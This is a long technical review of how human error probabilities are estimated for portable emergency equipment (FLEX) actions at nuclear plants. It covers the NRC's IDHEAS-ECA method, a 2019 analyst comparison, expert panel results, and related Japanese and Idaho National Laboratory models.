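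The fourth row shows the effect of adding weights instead of multiplying them. SPAR-H would multiply 1.6 by 10 to get 16, and the HEP would be 0.8. Chang and colleagues say that research on combined factors supports addition. But the NRC acknowledges that a simple sum may be a poor estimate when factors affect one another, and lists this as work still to do.

Addition slows the growth of the HEP, but the HEP can still exceed 1, as in the last row. An analyst would presumably treat 1.30 as certain failure. SPAR-H, by contrast, has an awkward correction for such cases.

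### Two headings for the same problem

Many of the attributes overlap, and the NRC warns analysts not to count one difficulty twice. In its example, a procedure offers several strategies, and choosing among them takes judgement. The analyst should rate the complexity of the choice and leave out the weight for judgement, because complexity is the "stronger attribute".

In the pump example, complexity raises the HEP less than the weight for judgement does. A choice among several strategies has a base HEP of 0.012, which combines with 0.05 for the unreliable gauge to give 0.061, whereas the weight for judgement gave 0.08. Complexity raises the HEP more only when the rest of the base is below about 0.02. For a harder task, where the rest of the base is above that level, an analyst who follows the advice gets a lower HEP than one who doesn't.

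The training attributes have a similar overlap, which matters for FLEX. A task outside the Systematic Approach to Training programme can count as "highly infrequent" training, which has a weight of 10 for decisions and physical work. The same kind of task is also given as an example of a separate attribute, poor control of training, which again has a weight of 10. An analyst who selects both attributes gets a combined weight of 19.

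Some of the 2018 panel thought that bringing FLEX into the programme would cut its HEPs by about a factor of ten, the same size as these weights. This agreement is encouraging unless the weights came from the panel, in which case comparing the method with the panel would be partly circular.

The method leaves the credit for catching mistakes even more to the analyst's judgement. The NRC gives criteria for when a crew could notice and correct an error, such as a visible cue and enough time, but no values for *R*<sub>e</sub>. An analyst who chose 10 would reduce an error probability of 0.08 to 0.008. Experts had estimated values from 2 to 20 for an earlier IDHEAS method, but only for licensed crews following well-practised procedures in a control room, so the NRC declined to reuse them. It also warns that the base HEPs already allow for ordinary checking by colleagues. The NRC's approach is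 more cautious than the Canadian procedure, which borrowed a tenfold credit from routine work.

### The chance of running out of time

For *Pt* the analyst estimates two ranges, one for the time required and one for the time available, and turns each into a probability distribution. *Pt* is the chance that the first time exceeds the second:

$$P_t = P(T_{\text{reqd}} > T_{\text{avail}}) = \int_0^\infty [1-F_{\text{reqd}}(t)]\,f_{\text{avail}}(t)\,dt$$

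Here *f*<sub>avail</sub>(*t*) describes how likely the available time is to be close to *t*, and the term in brackets is the chance that the crew need longer than *t*. The integral adds up the chance of being late over every possible available time.

The NRC works through a case in which half of all crews would finish within 20 minutes and 95 percent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow lognormal distributions, which have a longer tail toward high values, *Pt* is 0.0029. If the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution with the same two percentiles, *Pt* is 0.025, because an unusually early deadline is more likely under that distribution. If the analyst treats 30 minutes as a fixed deadline, *Pt* is 0.00013. The highest value is about 190 times the lowest, although the median times are the same in all three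 calculations.

The NRC recommends the lognormal distribution for the time required. It has too little information to recommend a distribution for the time available, and suggests trying several.

The two parts combine in the same way as the functions did:

$$\text{HEP} = 1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t)$$

If the supervisor's decision about the pump has those times, the HEP is 1 − 0.92 × 0.9971, or 0.083. With the Weibull distribution it is 0.10. The uncertainty about time contributes little here because *Pc* is much larger, but it could account for most of the HEP in a simple job with a tight deadline.

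*Pt* is harder to estimate for outdoor work, since an analyst may have no range of times to start from. The NRC offers a shortcut from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which analysed how long crews took in control-room simulators. The analyst supplies a typical time and assumes a lognormal spread of 0.28, so one crew in 20 takes more than about 1.6 times as long as the typical crew. The NRC allows the same spread for work outside the control room, but warns that *Pt* may then be too low.

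The calm-weather example of the Canadian procedure shows how optimistic the estimate can be. The crew had 240 minutes for a job expected to take 120. With a fixed deadline and a spread of 0.28, *Pt* is about 0.007. If field times vary twice as much, *Pt* is about 0.11. One crew in 20 would then need more than five hours for the two-hour job, which doesn't seem extreme for a site like Fukushima, where clearing a path for one fire engine took about that long.

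Splitting the calculation into *Pc* and *Pt* can also omit failures in which correcting a mistake takes too long. For *Pt*, the analyst assumes that people work at a normal pace without complications, and for *Pc*, that they have enough time. A crew may connect the wrong hose, notice, start again and miss the deadline as a result. Neither probability includes this failure unless the analyst widens the range of times to allow for such mistakes.

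### Where the numbers come from

The NRC staff took the base HEPs and weights mainly from IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of findings on human error from more than 300 sources. These include operating records and simulator sessions from nuclear plants, records from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sort the findings into 27 tables in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. Twenty tables cover the individual factors, and the rest cover subjects such as the lowest achievable error rates, combinations of factors, completion times and recovery from mistakes. Chang and colleagues add that the collection excludes HEPs calculated with other HRA methods, which avoids the kind of dependence SPAR-H has on THERP.

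These sources measure different things. To combine them, the NRC staff put the most trust in nuclear operating data collected systematically for HRA, and the least in laboratory experiments with students. They based each value on the most trusted data and adjusted it using the rest. Where a few studies had measured several problems at once, the staff estimated a range and took the middle. They acknowledge using interpolation and engineering judgement to fill out the tables, and they left a full account of how they reached each value to a separate document.

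For some problems, no error rates were available. IDHEAS-ECA gives these problems a weight of 1.1 if the literature suggested that they made performance worse, or 1.2 if studies had measured a harmful effect that nobody could convert into an error rate. These weights are placeholders until better data are available.

Every weight for staffing is 1.1. The combined weight is 1.6 if key people are missing, nobody is free to check the work, roles are unclear, workers lack the skills, the decision maker is unqualified and nobody controls fitness for duty. A procedure that requires a little judgement has the same weight. 1.6 is hard to believe as an estimate of how such a crew would perform, although an analyst can also allow for a shortage of people in *Pt*, because the work takes longer.

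Little of the evidence comes from disaster-like conditions. According to Chang and colleagues, the simulated scenarios generally last no more than two hours and involve a few malfunctions, while the maintenance data come from routine jobs with the usual checks and sign-offs.

The tables cover some of the conditions that crews faced at Fukushima. For physical work, poor lighting has a weight of 2, heavy protective clothing 1.5 and an unstable surface 2, for a combined weight of 3.5. Fine work in extreme cold, such as connecting lines to a pump, has a weight of 20. Sleep deprivation doubles the error rate for physical work but raises it by only 11 percent for decisions. Radiation has no weight of its own, although Fauchille and colleagues considered it the main cause of failed actions at Fukushima. An analyst has to account for it through the protective clothing, through a crew's reluctance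 to risk injury (a weight of 2), or through limits on how long people may stay, which affect *Pt*.

The rating for familiarity matters far more than any of these. For physical work, a scenario that staff train for but rarely meet has a base HEP of 0.001. An extremely rare scenario, such as the NRC's example of the Fukushima accident, has a base HEP of 0.35. A long blackout during a flood could fit either description, because crews have trained for it but nobody has experienced it. The software lets an analyst pick a value in between, but the analyst can't determine from the data which value is right. There have been too few accidents like Fukushima to measure an error rate, so the 0.35 must depend on judgement or on comparison with much smaller events.

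When a single critical task in such an event needs every function except teamwork, the familiarity ratings alone give a *Pc* of 0.69. Splitting the job into two critical tasks that each need the same four functions raises *Pc* to 0.91. The advice to use as few critical tasks as possible therefore has a large effect on the result in the situations with the least evidence.

### Stetkar's comments and the reviews that followed

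In *Comments on RIL-2020-02*, the risk consultant John Stetkar (2020) criticised the version of the method that the NRC had issued in February of that year. He liked the overview of the basic concepts but objected to much of the guidance. More than half of the 98 pages he sent the agency were about the worked examples.

One complaint was that the NRC's diagram and summary of the method left out the analysis of uncertainty, as if it were an afterthought. He also thought the guidance treated the PRA model as fixed, so that an HRA specialist would only fill in probabilities for failures somebody else had already listed. He considered it part of the specialist's job to look for variations on the scenario and for human failures missing from the model.

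Stetkar also wanted the analyst to describe everything in the plant that might affect the crew, even if it is not in the PRA. Operators in a severe accident may have to look after injured colleagues or worry about damage to expensive equipment that has no safety function. An analyst who considers only the modelled equipment may be too optimistic about how the crew will respond.

He did not ask for a formal reply, but in the 2022 version the NRC staff thanked him for his review and adopted all three of these points, some almost in his own words. He had also disagreed "very strongly" with a statement that PRAs typically do not model human errors made before an accident starts, and the staff dropped it.

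They did not change the five functions. IDHEAS-G divides the same functions into 68 detailed ways of failing, and Stetkar doubted that an analyst working with only five would identify what contributes most to a failure. A coarse description could also lead the analyst to choose different factors and so get a different HEP. The NRC simplified the method because the full set takes too long to use and it wanted staff to be able to explore "what-if" questions quickly. That trade is reasonable for routine inspection findings but less attractive for an unusual accident, where an analyst has little to work with beyond the details of how people might go wrong.

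The NRC's advisory committee was more enthusiastic about the programme. It called the work on IDHEAS-G and its scientific basis a "herculean task" and concluded that the new methods met the 2006 request. Chang and colleagues also report an independent review of IDHEAS-DATA, which checked whether the staff had classified and applied the published findings correctly. Such a review can catch a misread study, but it cannot catch values that are wrong for field work because nobody has studied such work.

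The NRC later paid PNNL to evaluate parts of the technical basis of the 2022 version. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes one part of that work, a workshop on estimating the time required and the time available. Four HRA experts from the NRC and two PRA experts from industry met for two and a half hours, and two more people from industry contributed by email. The participants discussed good practice, limitations and cautions but gave no numerical estimates. The technical findings were published in a separate report.

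The review was not very independent. Coles and Jefferson had helped write the PNNL analysis that produced the spread of 0.28, and two of the three NRC staff who wrote IDHEAS-ECA, Xing and Chang, oversaw the workshop project. People who know a method well can help find practical problems with it, but the workshop could not show whether the base HEPs and weights are right.

No other exercise has shown that yet either. Chang and colleagues count a 2019 workshop, where six analysts applied the method to FLEX actions, as one of its tests. But the NRC says in the 2022 version that the workshop neither verified nor validated the method, because the analysts skipped the early steps and started by choosing factors in the software. The workshop confirmed only that people could use the tables to calculate an error probability. The NRC still accepts IDHEAS-ECA for use in its regulatory decisions.

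## Analysts apply IDHEAS-ECA to FLEX actions

In late 2019 the NRC tested a draft of IDHEAS-ECA on actions much like those its expert panel had assessed the year before. Susan Cooper and Carmen Franklin of the NRC describe the test in the second volume of *Applying HRA to FLEX*, whose first volume covers the panel. Three analysts from the NRC and three from industry calculated HEPs, all using the same software and scenario descriptions. For moving a portable generator, most of them got 0.001, whereas the panel's average for that job in a flood was 0.14.

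### Two plants and three scenarios

In September and October 2019 the team visited a boiling-water reactor and a pressurised-water reactor, which industry representatives had picked from plants that volunteered. Much of what the team saw makes errors less likely. The generator cables had standard colour codes, the hoses had standard connections, and instruction cards were on or near the equipment. At the boiling-water reactor, blue labels marked the breakers that staff open for FLEX load shedding. At the other plant, the written procedure copied the layout of the breaker panel.

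Security staff drove the tractors at the pressurised-water reactor. Many were local people who farmed, and they felt insulted at having to take tractor training. A senior operator there could not name a difficult FLEX action, and thought FLEX work was generally easier than the usual emergency procedures, though staff practised it less often.

The visits also showed that few plants could say how much debris to expect, so many had entered the longest clearing time that the rest of their FLEX timetable allowed. A plant with longer-lasting batteries might therefore list a longer time for the same debris. Debris removal will always fit into a timetable made this way, so the fit is not evidence that a crew could clear the route in time. The analysts nevertheless relied on the plants' timetables and exercises when they assumed that every action was feasible.

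In the main scenario, an earthquake damages the boiling-water reactor's switchyard and cuts off grid power. One emergency diesel is out of service for a ten-year rebuild, and the other fails to start. The crew must recognise an ELAP within an hour, finish shedding loads by 90 minutes and clear the debris by two hours. They start to deploy the generator at three hours, and it supplies critical equipment by five and a half hours.

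The analysts assessed the ELAP decision, load shedding, the generator and containment venting. They left out the portable pump because they expected to learn the same lessons from it as from the generator, and refuelling because they lacked the time. They also assumed that the crew cleared the debris successfully. Cooper and Franklin explain that nobody knew how much debris there would be and that the work needs only ordinary skills. Not knowing the amount is a poor reason to assume success, though it is a good reason not to calculate an HEP.

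The other two scenarios involve no external disaster. In one, a pressurised-water reactor loses the pumps that feed its steam generators. The plant has changed its emergency procedure so that operators can call for a portable pump before resorting to feed and bleed. Deploying the pump takes about an hour, but in a typical PRA the operators reach the point for feed and bleed after about 45 minutes. The team therefore let the last installed pump run for an hour before it failed, and assumed this would leave enough time. The analysts assessed only the decision to use the portable pump.

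The other fair-weather scenario is a blackout at a different pressurised-water reactor, where one diesel generator is out of service for long repairs. Staff have already parked and connected three large portable generators. The control room has an extra operator at all hours, whose job is to recognise the blackout and send a designated colleague to start the portable generators. The team assumed the existence of some written guidance that the real plant did not have.

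### Results by analyst

The analysts met for two and a half days in December 2019. Each entered their own choices in the software, explained them to the others and could then revise them, though the organisers encouraged them to record their first choices. One of the six did not supply complete results, so the table gives HEPs for the other five. Cooper and Franklin identify these analysts only by letter, and a reader therefore cannot tell whether the NRC's analysts gave higher HEPs than the industry's.

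| Action | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an ELAP, clear procedure | 0.0011 | 0.141 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
| Declare an ELAP, ambiguous procedure | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 |
| Declare an ELAP, ambiguous procedure and unclear whether power will return | – | 0.08 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Shed loads | 0.006 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Transport the generator | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
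| Connect and start the generator | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Vent the containment | – | 0.0021 | 0.027 | 0.027 | – |
| Fair weather: decide to use the portable pump | 0.0033 | 0.016 | 0.0042 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| Fair weather: start the connected generators | 0.0031 | 0.025 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 0.0011 |

For load shedding and the generator, much of the spread in the estimates comes from whether analysts thought the crew would feel short of time. Analysts A, D and E all rated load shedding as an infrequent scenario with many simple steps, which gives an error probability of 0.002. A also selected time pressure, which tripled the probability. E did not select time pressure for load shedding, which the crew must finish in half an hour, but did select it for moving and connecting the generator, for which they have hours.

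Analyst C noted that nobody would check the load shedding. The method has only a placeholder weight of 1.1 for this, which raised the HEP from 0.0030 to 0.0031.

Two of the method's headings fit the difficulty of deciding to use the portable pump. Analyst D treated the decision as a choice among several strategies, which has a base HEP of 0.012, and got 0.013. Analyst E treated it as a procedure that requires judgement, which only multiplies the lowest HEP by about 1.6, and got 0.0017. Both descriptions are reasonable, yet D's HEP is nearly eight times E's. Analyst B's result of 0.016 is not fully comparable with the others because it includes the physical work of deploying the pump, which the other analysts had agreed to leave out.

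Agreement between analysts can also mislead. Four of them gave 0.001 for moving the generator, but A, B and C based this on a possible error in the physical work, whereas D considered only a failure of coordination between teams. For venting, which they assessed after the workshop, C and D selected the same problems under every heading. They often differed elsewhere, so they may have worked together.

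The analysts thought their results for the connected generators were all reasonable, even though the highest was 23 times the lowest. Analysts would probably differ more in ordinary practice, because here the team had already gathered the facts and written the timelines. Earlier comparisons of HRA methods had found that analysts often disagree about what is happening in a scenario before they calculate anything.

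### Declaring an ELAP under three sets of instructions

In the first version of the ELAP decision, the batteries are short-lived and the procedure is clear. Operators who do not expect to restore a main power bus within the hour go to the flowchart sheet headed "ELAP". Three analysts found nothing that would make the decision harder than usual and estimated a human error probability of 0.0011. Analyst E allowed for distractions and estimated 0.0027.

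Analyst B's figure of 0.141 is an outlier among the five, and almost all of it comes from a rating for conflicting goals. B expected operators to try several ways of recovering power and did not know how long they would wait for more information. B also noted that operators would rather not shed loads that they might have to restore minutes later. Much the same worry had troubled the 2018 panel most, and B was the only analyst to use the method to represent it.

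In the second version the batteries last about four hours. The procedure tells operators to declare an ELAP if they cannot restore power within four hours, and a note adds that they must decide within one. Operators therefore have to predict whether power can be restored in the remaining three hours. Cooper and Franklin's tables show that only A and D got a higher HEP than before, although their text reports an increase for every analyst except C. B's HEP fell from 0.141 to 0.03 because B replaced the rating for conflicting goals with a milder one for uncertain information. E's fell slightly because E no longer counted distractions, although nothing in the new version would reduce them.

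As a result, the average HEP falls from 0.029 with the clear procedure to 0.013 with the ambiguous one, which can't be right if the analysts understood the two versions the same way. Without B's estimates, the average rises from 0.0015 to 0.0087. B also wrote that the example procedure should be rated level 3 to 5 for uncertain information, but entered level 2. Level 3 would have given an HEP of about 0.05.

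The third version keeps the ambiguous procedure and makes it less obvious that power will stay off. There might be little damage on the site, for example, and only incomplete reports from outside. Four analysts gave results, from 0.016 to 0.10, with an average of 0.059. All four selected "procedure requires judgement", but they disagreed about the main source of difficulty:

- B chose unreliable information. With the need for judgement, this gives 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08, the same calculation as for the supervisor with the doubtful gauge in the previous section.
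- D chose ambiguous criteria for the decision, which gives 0.016.
- E chose ambiguity in understanding the situation, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.10.
- C chose ambiguous criteria, slightly unreliable information and unpredictable events, and still got only 0.038.

Analyst C listed the most problems but got an HEP less than half of E's. The analysts seem to have agreed about what the crew would face, but they disagreed about which of the method's phrases described it, and the method assigns very different numbers to those phrases.

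### Why the values are so much lower than the panel's

The gap between the panel's estimates and the analysts' is large enough to change a PRA's conclusions about FLEX. If failures are independent, the chance of failing at least one of four tasks (using the clear procedure, shedding loads, moving the generator and connecting it) is between 0.005 and 0.02 for four of the analysts and 0.15 for B. The panel's values for the same tasks give 0.44 in fair weather and 0.53 in the flood, after correction of the averaging error for the ELAP. If the equipment itself works and any failure leads to core damage, FLEX would cut the frequency of core damage in these blackouts by a factor of about 2 on the panel's figures and 50 to 200 on those of most analysts.

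Cooper and Franklin attribute the lower values mainly to better information about the plants. In the preface to the first volume, Xing and colleagues add that plants improved their FLEX programmes between 2018 and 2019. The scenarios and estimation methods also differed.

Debris removal explains little of the gap between the analysts' and the panel's estimates. The analysts assumed that it succeeded, and the panel kept it separate from transport and declined to give it a useful HEP. Time also explains little of the gap for the physical tasks, because the panel assumed there was enough and the analysts did not consistently calculate the chance of running out. Time may matter for the ELAP declaration, because the panel counted a late one as a failure.

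The effect of the weather is easier to judge, because the panel assessed most tasks both in fair weather and in a flood. The analysts' earthquake scenario had no flooding or storm, so the panel's fair-weather values are the better comparison, but using them closes only a small part of the gap. For transport, the panel's HEP falls from 0.14 to 0.057, which is still 57 times the analysts' usual estimate.

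Training could account for much of the rest. The table shows the panel's fair-weather values divided by ten, the reduction some panelists expected from formal training.

| Task | Panel, flood | Panel, fair weather | Fair weather, divided by ten | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed loads | 0.08 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.002–0.006 |
| Transport the generator | 0.14 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Connect and start the generator | 0.16 | 0.088 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.012 |
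| Declare an ELAP | 0.29 (corrected) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.016–0.10 (third version) |

The reduced values are within or close to the analysts' ranges, except for transport. This explanation is doubtful, though, because the factor of ten was a round guess and there is little evidence that training had changed so much in a year. Cooper and Franklin report that most or all plants had used the Systematic Approach to Training to design their FLEX courses. They cite industry guidance from April 2018, so some of the change may have been in what the NRC's teams knew about the training. At the pressurised-water reactor, staff still trained on some FLEX actions every three years and on others every four, with occasional practice in between, much as the panel had assumed.

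For the ELAP, the estimates depend heavily on how the procedure is worded. The panel's plant had a rule like the one in the analysts' second and third versions, with one hour to decide and a four-hour forecast. The panel's fair-weather blackout is closest to the third version, since in both the site looks normal and nobody knows when power will return. The panel's average there is 0.31, about five times the analysts' 0.059. Comparing the panel's 0.31 with the 0.0011 that three analysts gave for the clear procedure would produce a ratio of almost 300, but much of that difference comes from the better-written instruction.

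Details of the plant matter too. The panel had to imagine a typical site, and its members pictured different ones. The analysts had walked the routes or could ask people who had. At the boiling-water reactor, the analysts knew that load shedding involved few breakers, nearly all in one room and all with blue labels, whereas the panel had assumed 18 breakers without special labels.

Even so, 0.002 looks low for load shedding, because it roughly equals the German maintenance workers' error rate for a single breaker. At that rate, a crew with ten breakers to open would have about a 0.02 chance of making at least one error. The analysts' lower figure may be defensible if missing one breaker doesn't count as failure. FLEX experts at the pressurised-water reactor said one missed load would probably make little difference to the batteries.

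Better information should make an estimate more accurate, but it lowers the HEP only if the facts turn out better than people had assumed, as they did at these two plants. Both plants had volunteered, and Cooper and Franklin warn analysts to check that another plant has prepared in a similar way. They suggest a checklist for judging how close a plant comes to an "ideal" FLEX programme.

The method may also push the results down. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA starts from a very low HEP and raises it only for the problems they select. For moving the generator, all four analysts who rated the crew's familiarity with the scenario chose the level with the lowest base HEP, 0.001. The panel's HEP of 0.14 is between that and the 0.35 for events like Fukushima, so the analysts could have matched it with the same software by choosing a different level. The level they chose may not be right for an earthquake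 and blackout that no US crew has experienced.

A reader can estimate from the two volumes how the weather affected the panel's judgements and, roughly, how a vague procedure affected the analysts' results. Nobody can separate the effects of training, plant details, the method and the choice of people, because all four changed at once. The NRC could have separated some of them by asking the same analysts to apply IDHEAS-ECA to the panel's flood scenario, or by asking the panel about the boiling-water reactor.

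The NRC had wanted to use the panel's values as benchmarks for the method. Cooper and Franklin treat the lower HEPs as support for their view that analysts who lack details tend to be pessimistic. They may be right, but if a gap of this size can always be explained by differences between scenarios, the NRC cannot use the panel's values to test the method.

Another weakness is the analysts' assumption that FLEX equipment is robust and simple to operate, and so needs less training than permanently installed equipment. Cooper and Franklin call recent difficulties in starting and running the equipment "critically important", and say that the HEPs would be different if the assumption were wrong.

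### Use in the NRC's standard plant models

By the time it published the two volumes in December 2020, the NRC had added FLEX strategies to all of its Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which are its own PRAs of the operating reactors. Most of the HEPs in these models are industry averages with no detailed analysis behind them. The NRC has been exploring whether to replace SPAR-H with IDHEAS-ECA when its staff need better estimates.

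The first worked example, in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* (2023), was the failure to start feed and bleed. This emergency cooling method is not a FLEX action, but the 2018 panel had compared it with declaring an ELAP. Christopher Hunter, who wrote the paper with Pan and colleagues, had been one of the six analysts in the 2019 trial. The standard models use an HEP of 0.02 for this failure at every pressurised-water reactor, but IDHEAS-ECA gave 0.004. Most of the 0.004 came from the chance that operators would miss a signal among competing alarms.

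The lower figure depends on two choices the analysts found hard to settle. They assumed that a typical crew would need five minutes and have 20 available. If one crew in 20 takes more than twice the typical time, the chance of running out of time is 0.0005, which barely affects the total HEP. If one in 20 takes more than three times the typical time, the chance is 0.02, and the total HEP rises to about 0.024, slightly above the old value. They also assumed operators who understood the situation would not hesitate, since the procedure specifies what to do. Allowing for hesitation while operators try to restore the normal pumps could raise the cognitive part of the HEP to 0.02. Hesitation was also the panel's main concern about the ELAP.

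In slides presented with the paper, Hunter and colleagues named FLEX actions as a possible next step. They also noted that the method has a practical minimum HEP of 0.001 unless the analyst gives credit for catching mistakes. Four of the five analysts in 2019 had therefore given towing a generator after an earthquake about the lowest HEP the method normally produces.

An NRC working group then applied IDHEAS-ECA to more of the failures in the standard models, including some FLEX actions. According to James Chang of the NRC, the group split each FLEX action into several critical tasks, such as transport, set-up and operation, whereas one task was enough for every action inside the plant. The group found the guidance on splitting actions adequate, but had more trouble deciding when it could leave out failures of understanding and decision making. It also could not confidently choose a level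 for factors with a ten-point scale. The 2019 analysts had faced both problems with the ELAP.

The NRC responded by starting a desktop guide, which will explain each factor in more detail and may change some of the numbers. The guide will draw on new simulator data, which early comparisons suggest differ noticeably from maintenance data. This difference could matter for FLEX, because hauling and connecting equipment is more like maintenance than control-room work. Chang also reports that data are still scarce on how long crews take to carry out actions outside the control room.

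Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, sent the working group's results to the NRC offices that regulate reactors. He called them "a good start" on a collection of examples for future analyses. The group had recalculated the frequency of core damage with its new HEPs for the main failures in the standard models, and had used two hypothetical incidents to test whether the new values could change a regulatory decision. Smith lists the FLEX evaluations separately and does not link them to the core damage calculations. The group also recommended improvements to the method and its guidance.

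## Other models from Japan, the United States and Spain

IDHEAS-ECA deals only roughly with emergencies that last days, crews who depend on one another, and exhausted staff. Research groups in Japan, the US and Spain have worked on parts of this problem, mostly by extending older methods.

### Steps that cannot fail

Japan's Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry (CRIEPI) begins with a narrative, a written account of the conditions that could affect how people perform in a particular accident at a particular plant. Kirimoto, Miura and colleagues explain in *NRRC HRA upgrading, and research plan of HRA method development* that the institute adapted the idea from the IDHEAS programme.

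Nonose, Kirimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Models and Knowhow for Human Reliability Analysis on Portable Equipment*, apply it to long outdoor jobs. They sort the steps to reduce a problem EPRI had with long procedures, for which it had obtained implausibly high HEPs. Essential steps are those the job cannot succeed without, and recovery steps are checks that could catch a mistake in an essential step. All other steps, such as those that only protect the workers or the machine, affect the time but not the HEP.

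Even an essential step can get an HEP of zero. This applies if failure is hard to imagine, if practised staff do the step automatically, or if a failure would be obvious at once and stop the work. The worked example is a job at an imaginary plant, where staff use a pump truck to supply seawater to a pit:

| Step | HEP | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the site | 0 | Staff know the way and the roads are good |
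| Lay the hose | 0 | Some bends do no harm, and staff can easily correct bad ones |
| Connect the hose | 0, unless there are several connections to confuse | A loose coupling still passes water, and staff would soon notice a detached one |
| Start the engine | 0 if it takes one button | Nothing else can happen until it starts |
| Set a four-way selector | A value from THERP | Someone could turn it to the wrong position |
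| Use the fuelling gun | 0 | Automatic skill |

By comparison, the NRC's panel estimated an error probability of 0.058 for moving a pump in fair weather and 0.078 for connecting it. The zeros are based on what staff might say in interviews about a site in good order, whereas at Fukushima debris hid the hose connection. An analyst could include debris in the narrative and remove the zero, but THERP has no value for that step to replace it.

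For steps that do get a number, Nonose and colleagues normally credit no more than two checks. They also suggest a minimum HEP of 0.00001 if people check only their own work, and 0.000001 if someone else checks it too. These limits come from THERP. They are far below any HEP that the American methods give for a whole FLEX action, so they do little to prevent optimistic estimates.

The approach does address long emergencies, because staff must refuel a pump repeatedly. Nonose and colleagues worry that adding up the HEP of every refuelling could give a total above 1, and they argue that people get better with practice. If refuelling has three steps with HEPs of *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃, the first refuelling has an HEP of *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃. The analyst keeps *E*₁ the same for later refuellings but multiplies *E*₂ + *E*₃ by 19/20, 6/7 and 1/2 for the second, third and fourth, and drops it for the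 fifth. If each step starts at 0.003, five refuellings add up to about 0.035, compared with 0.045 without these reductions.

The total exceeds 1 only because the analyst adds the probabilities. The usual formula for the probability of at least one failure never gives a result above 1, so there is no arithmetical reason to assume that crews learn. In this model, the HEP can only fall as the emergency goes on, but a crew on its second night without sleep might well make more mistakes at the twentieth refuelling than at the fifth, and a relief crew would have to start learning from the beginning.

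### Messages between crews

CRIEPI's most useful addition covers communication between people who work in different places. Older methods treat the chance of a misunderstanding as zero when people talk face to face, and have no direct estimate for conversations by telephone or radio. Nonose and colleagues treat forgetting to pass on a message, saying it wrongly and hearing it wrongly as separate failures. For saying it wrongly, they borrow THERP's value of 0.0048 for writing down an item incorrectly in a procedure, although that task is not much like speaking through a mask over a bad line.

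They also treat the staff of the emergency operations facility, where managers decide whether to send out equipment, as a single crew. To estimate the chance of a wrong decision there, they use EPRI's control-room decision trees, replacing "control room" with the name of the facility. Control-room staff can count as an extra crew who might catch the mistake, but after core damage they may be waiting for the facility's managers to decide.

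Two years later, in *Development of Human Error Probability Evaluation Model*, Takeda, Kirimoto and colleagues (2024) replaced the borrowed values for messages with expert estimates. Nine experts, among them utility staff, psychologists and HRA analysts, chose the factors for each of the three failures in one workshop and estimated the HEPs in another. For forgetting to send a message, the analyst asks whether the message is the top priority, whether the sender's workload is high, whether training is poor, and whether anyone would notice the omission. The 16 combinations of answers have HEPs from about 0.00002 to 0.07.

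The message's priority affects the HEP most. With every other factor at its worst, the HEP is 0.07 for a message that can wait and 0.00015 for one that can't. For the late news of the pump changeover at Fukushima's unit 3, an analyst would have had to decide in advance whether the message was the top priority, and that decision could have changed the HEP by a factor of nearly 500.

Long hours and lack of sleep appear only as two items in a list under "workload", which also includes interruptions and anxiety about a damaged core. Any one item is enough for a "high" rating. In a severe accident the rating would be high from the start, so fatigue could not raise the HEP further.

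### Delays that carry over

Idaho National Laboratory's EMRALD software (Event Modeling Risk Assessment using Linked Diagrams) accounts for delays that carry over from one task to the next. If clearing a road takes an extra hour, for example, everything that has to travel along it is an hour late. Most HRA methods miss this effect because they either assume that a crew has enough time or calculate the chance of running out separately for each action. EMRALD simulates an accident as a sequence of states. In each run, it draws a duration for every task, passes any delay on to later tasks, and randomly determines whether people make a mistake or equipment fails.

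Park, Ulrich and colleagues (2021) simulated an extended loss of AC power (ELAP) 100,000 times in *Modeling FLEX Human Actions Using the EMRALD Dynamic Risk Assessment Tool*. Staff first declare the ELAP, which takes 5 minutes on average, and clear debris, which takes 60. Contractors then install a portable generator and a pump for the steam generators. Much later, operators use the pump to refill a water tank. The strategy succeeded in only 29.8 percent of runs.

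| Action | Minutes available | Average minutes needed | Runs that failed through a mistake | Runs that failed through lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the generator | 240 | 195 | 4,977 | 19,189 |
| Install the pump | 240 | 195 | 3,785 | 12,380 |
| Refill the tank | 1,320 | 1,265 | 3,543 | 25,892 |

Lateness caused more than four-fifths of the human failures, even though there is enough time on average for every action. A comparison of the averages alone would have found all three actions feasible. Delays also carried over from one action to the next. The generator and the pump have identical times, but the generator was late in about 20 percent of the runs that reached that step and the pump in about 17 percent. This is probably because both depend on the same road being cleared, so runs with slow debris removal had often already failed at the generator.

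Park and colleagues had almost no data on durations, so their 29.8 percent is not a usable estimate of how often FLEX works. They assumed that every time has a standard deviation of half its average. The wait before work on refilling the tank can start, which averages 1,200 minutes, therefore ranges from about 600 to 1,800. If the wait were exactly 1,200 minutes, even the longest times they allow for the work itself would fit in the time available. None of the 25,892 late runs would then fail for lateness, and the strategy would succeed in about 56 percent of runs.

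Other assumptions are optimistic. The upper limit for debris removal is 89 minutes, which matches the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the average of four measurements, but an individual crew could easily take longer. The crew always declare the ELAP within 8 minutes, whereas the NRC's panel expected the person in charge to wait most of an hour. Raising the declaration time from 5 minutes to 60 would raise the average time for the generator to 250 minutes, past the deadline.

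The model represents interaction between crews only through these shared delays. The same contractors install both machines, and the times fit only if they work on both at once, because one team doing the jobs in turn would need more than 300 minutes. The human error probabilities are constants from SPAR-H, between 0.05 and 0.06, and do not rise as people tire, even for a task 20 hours into the accident.

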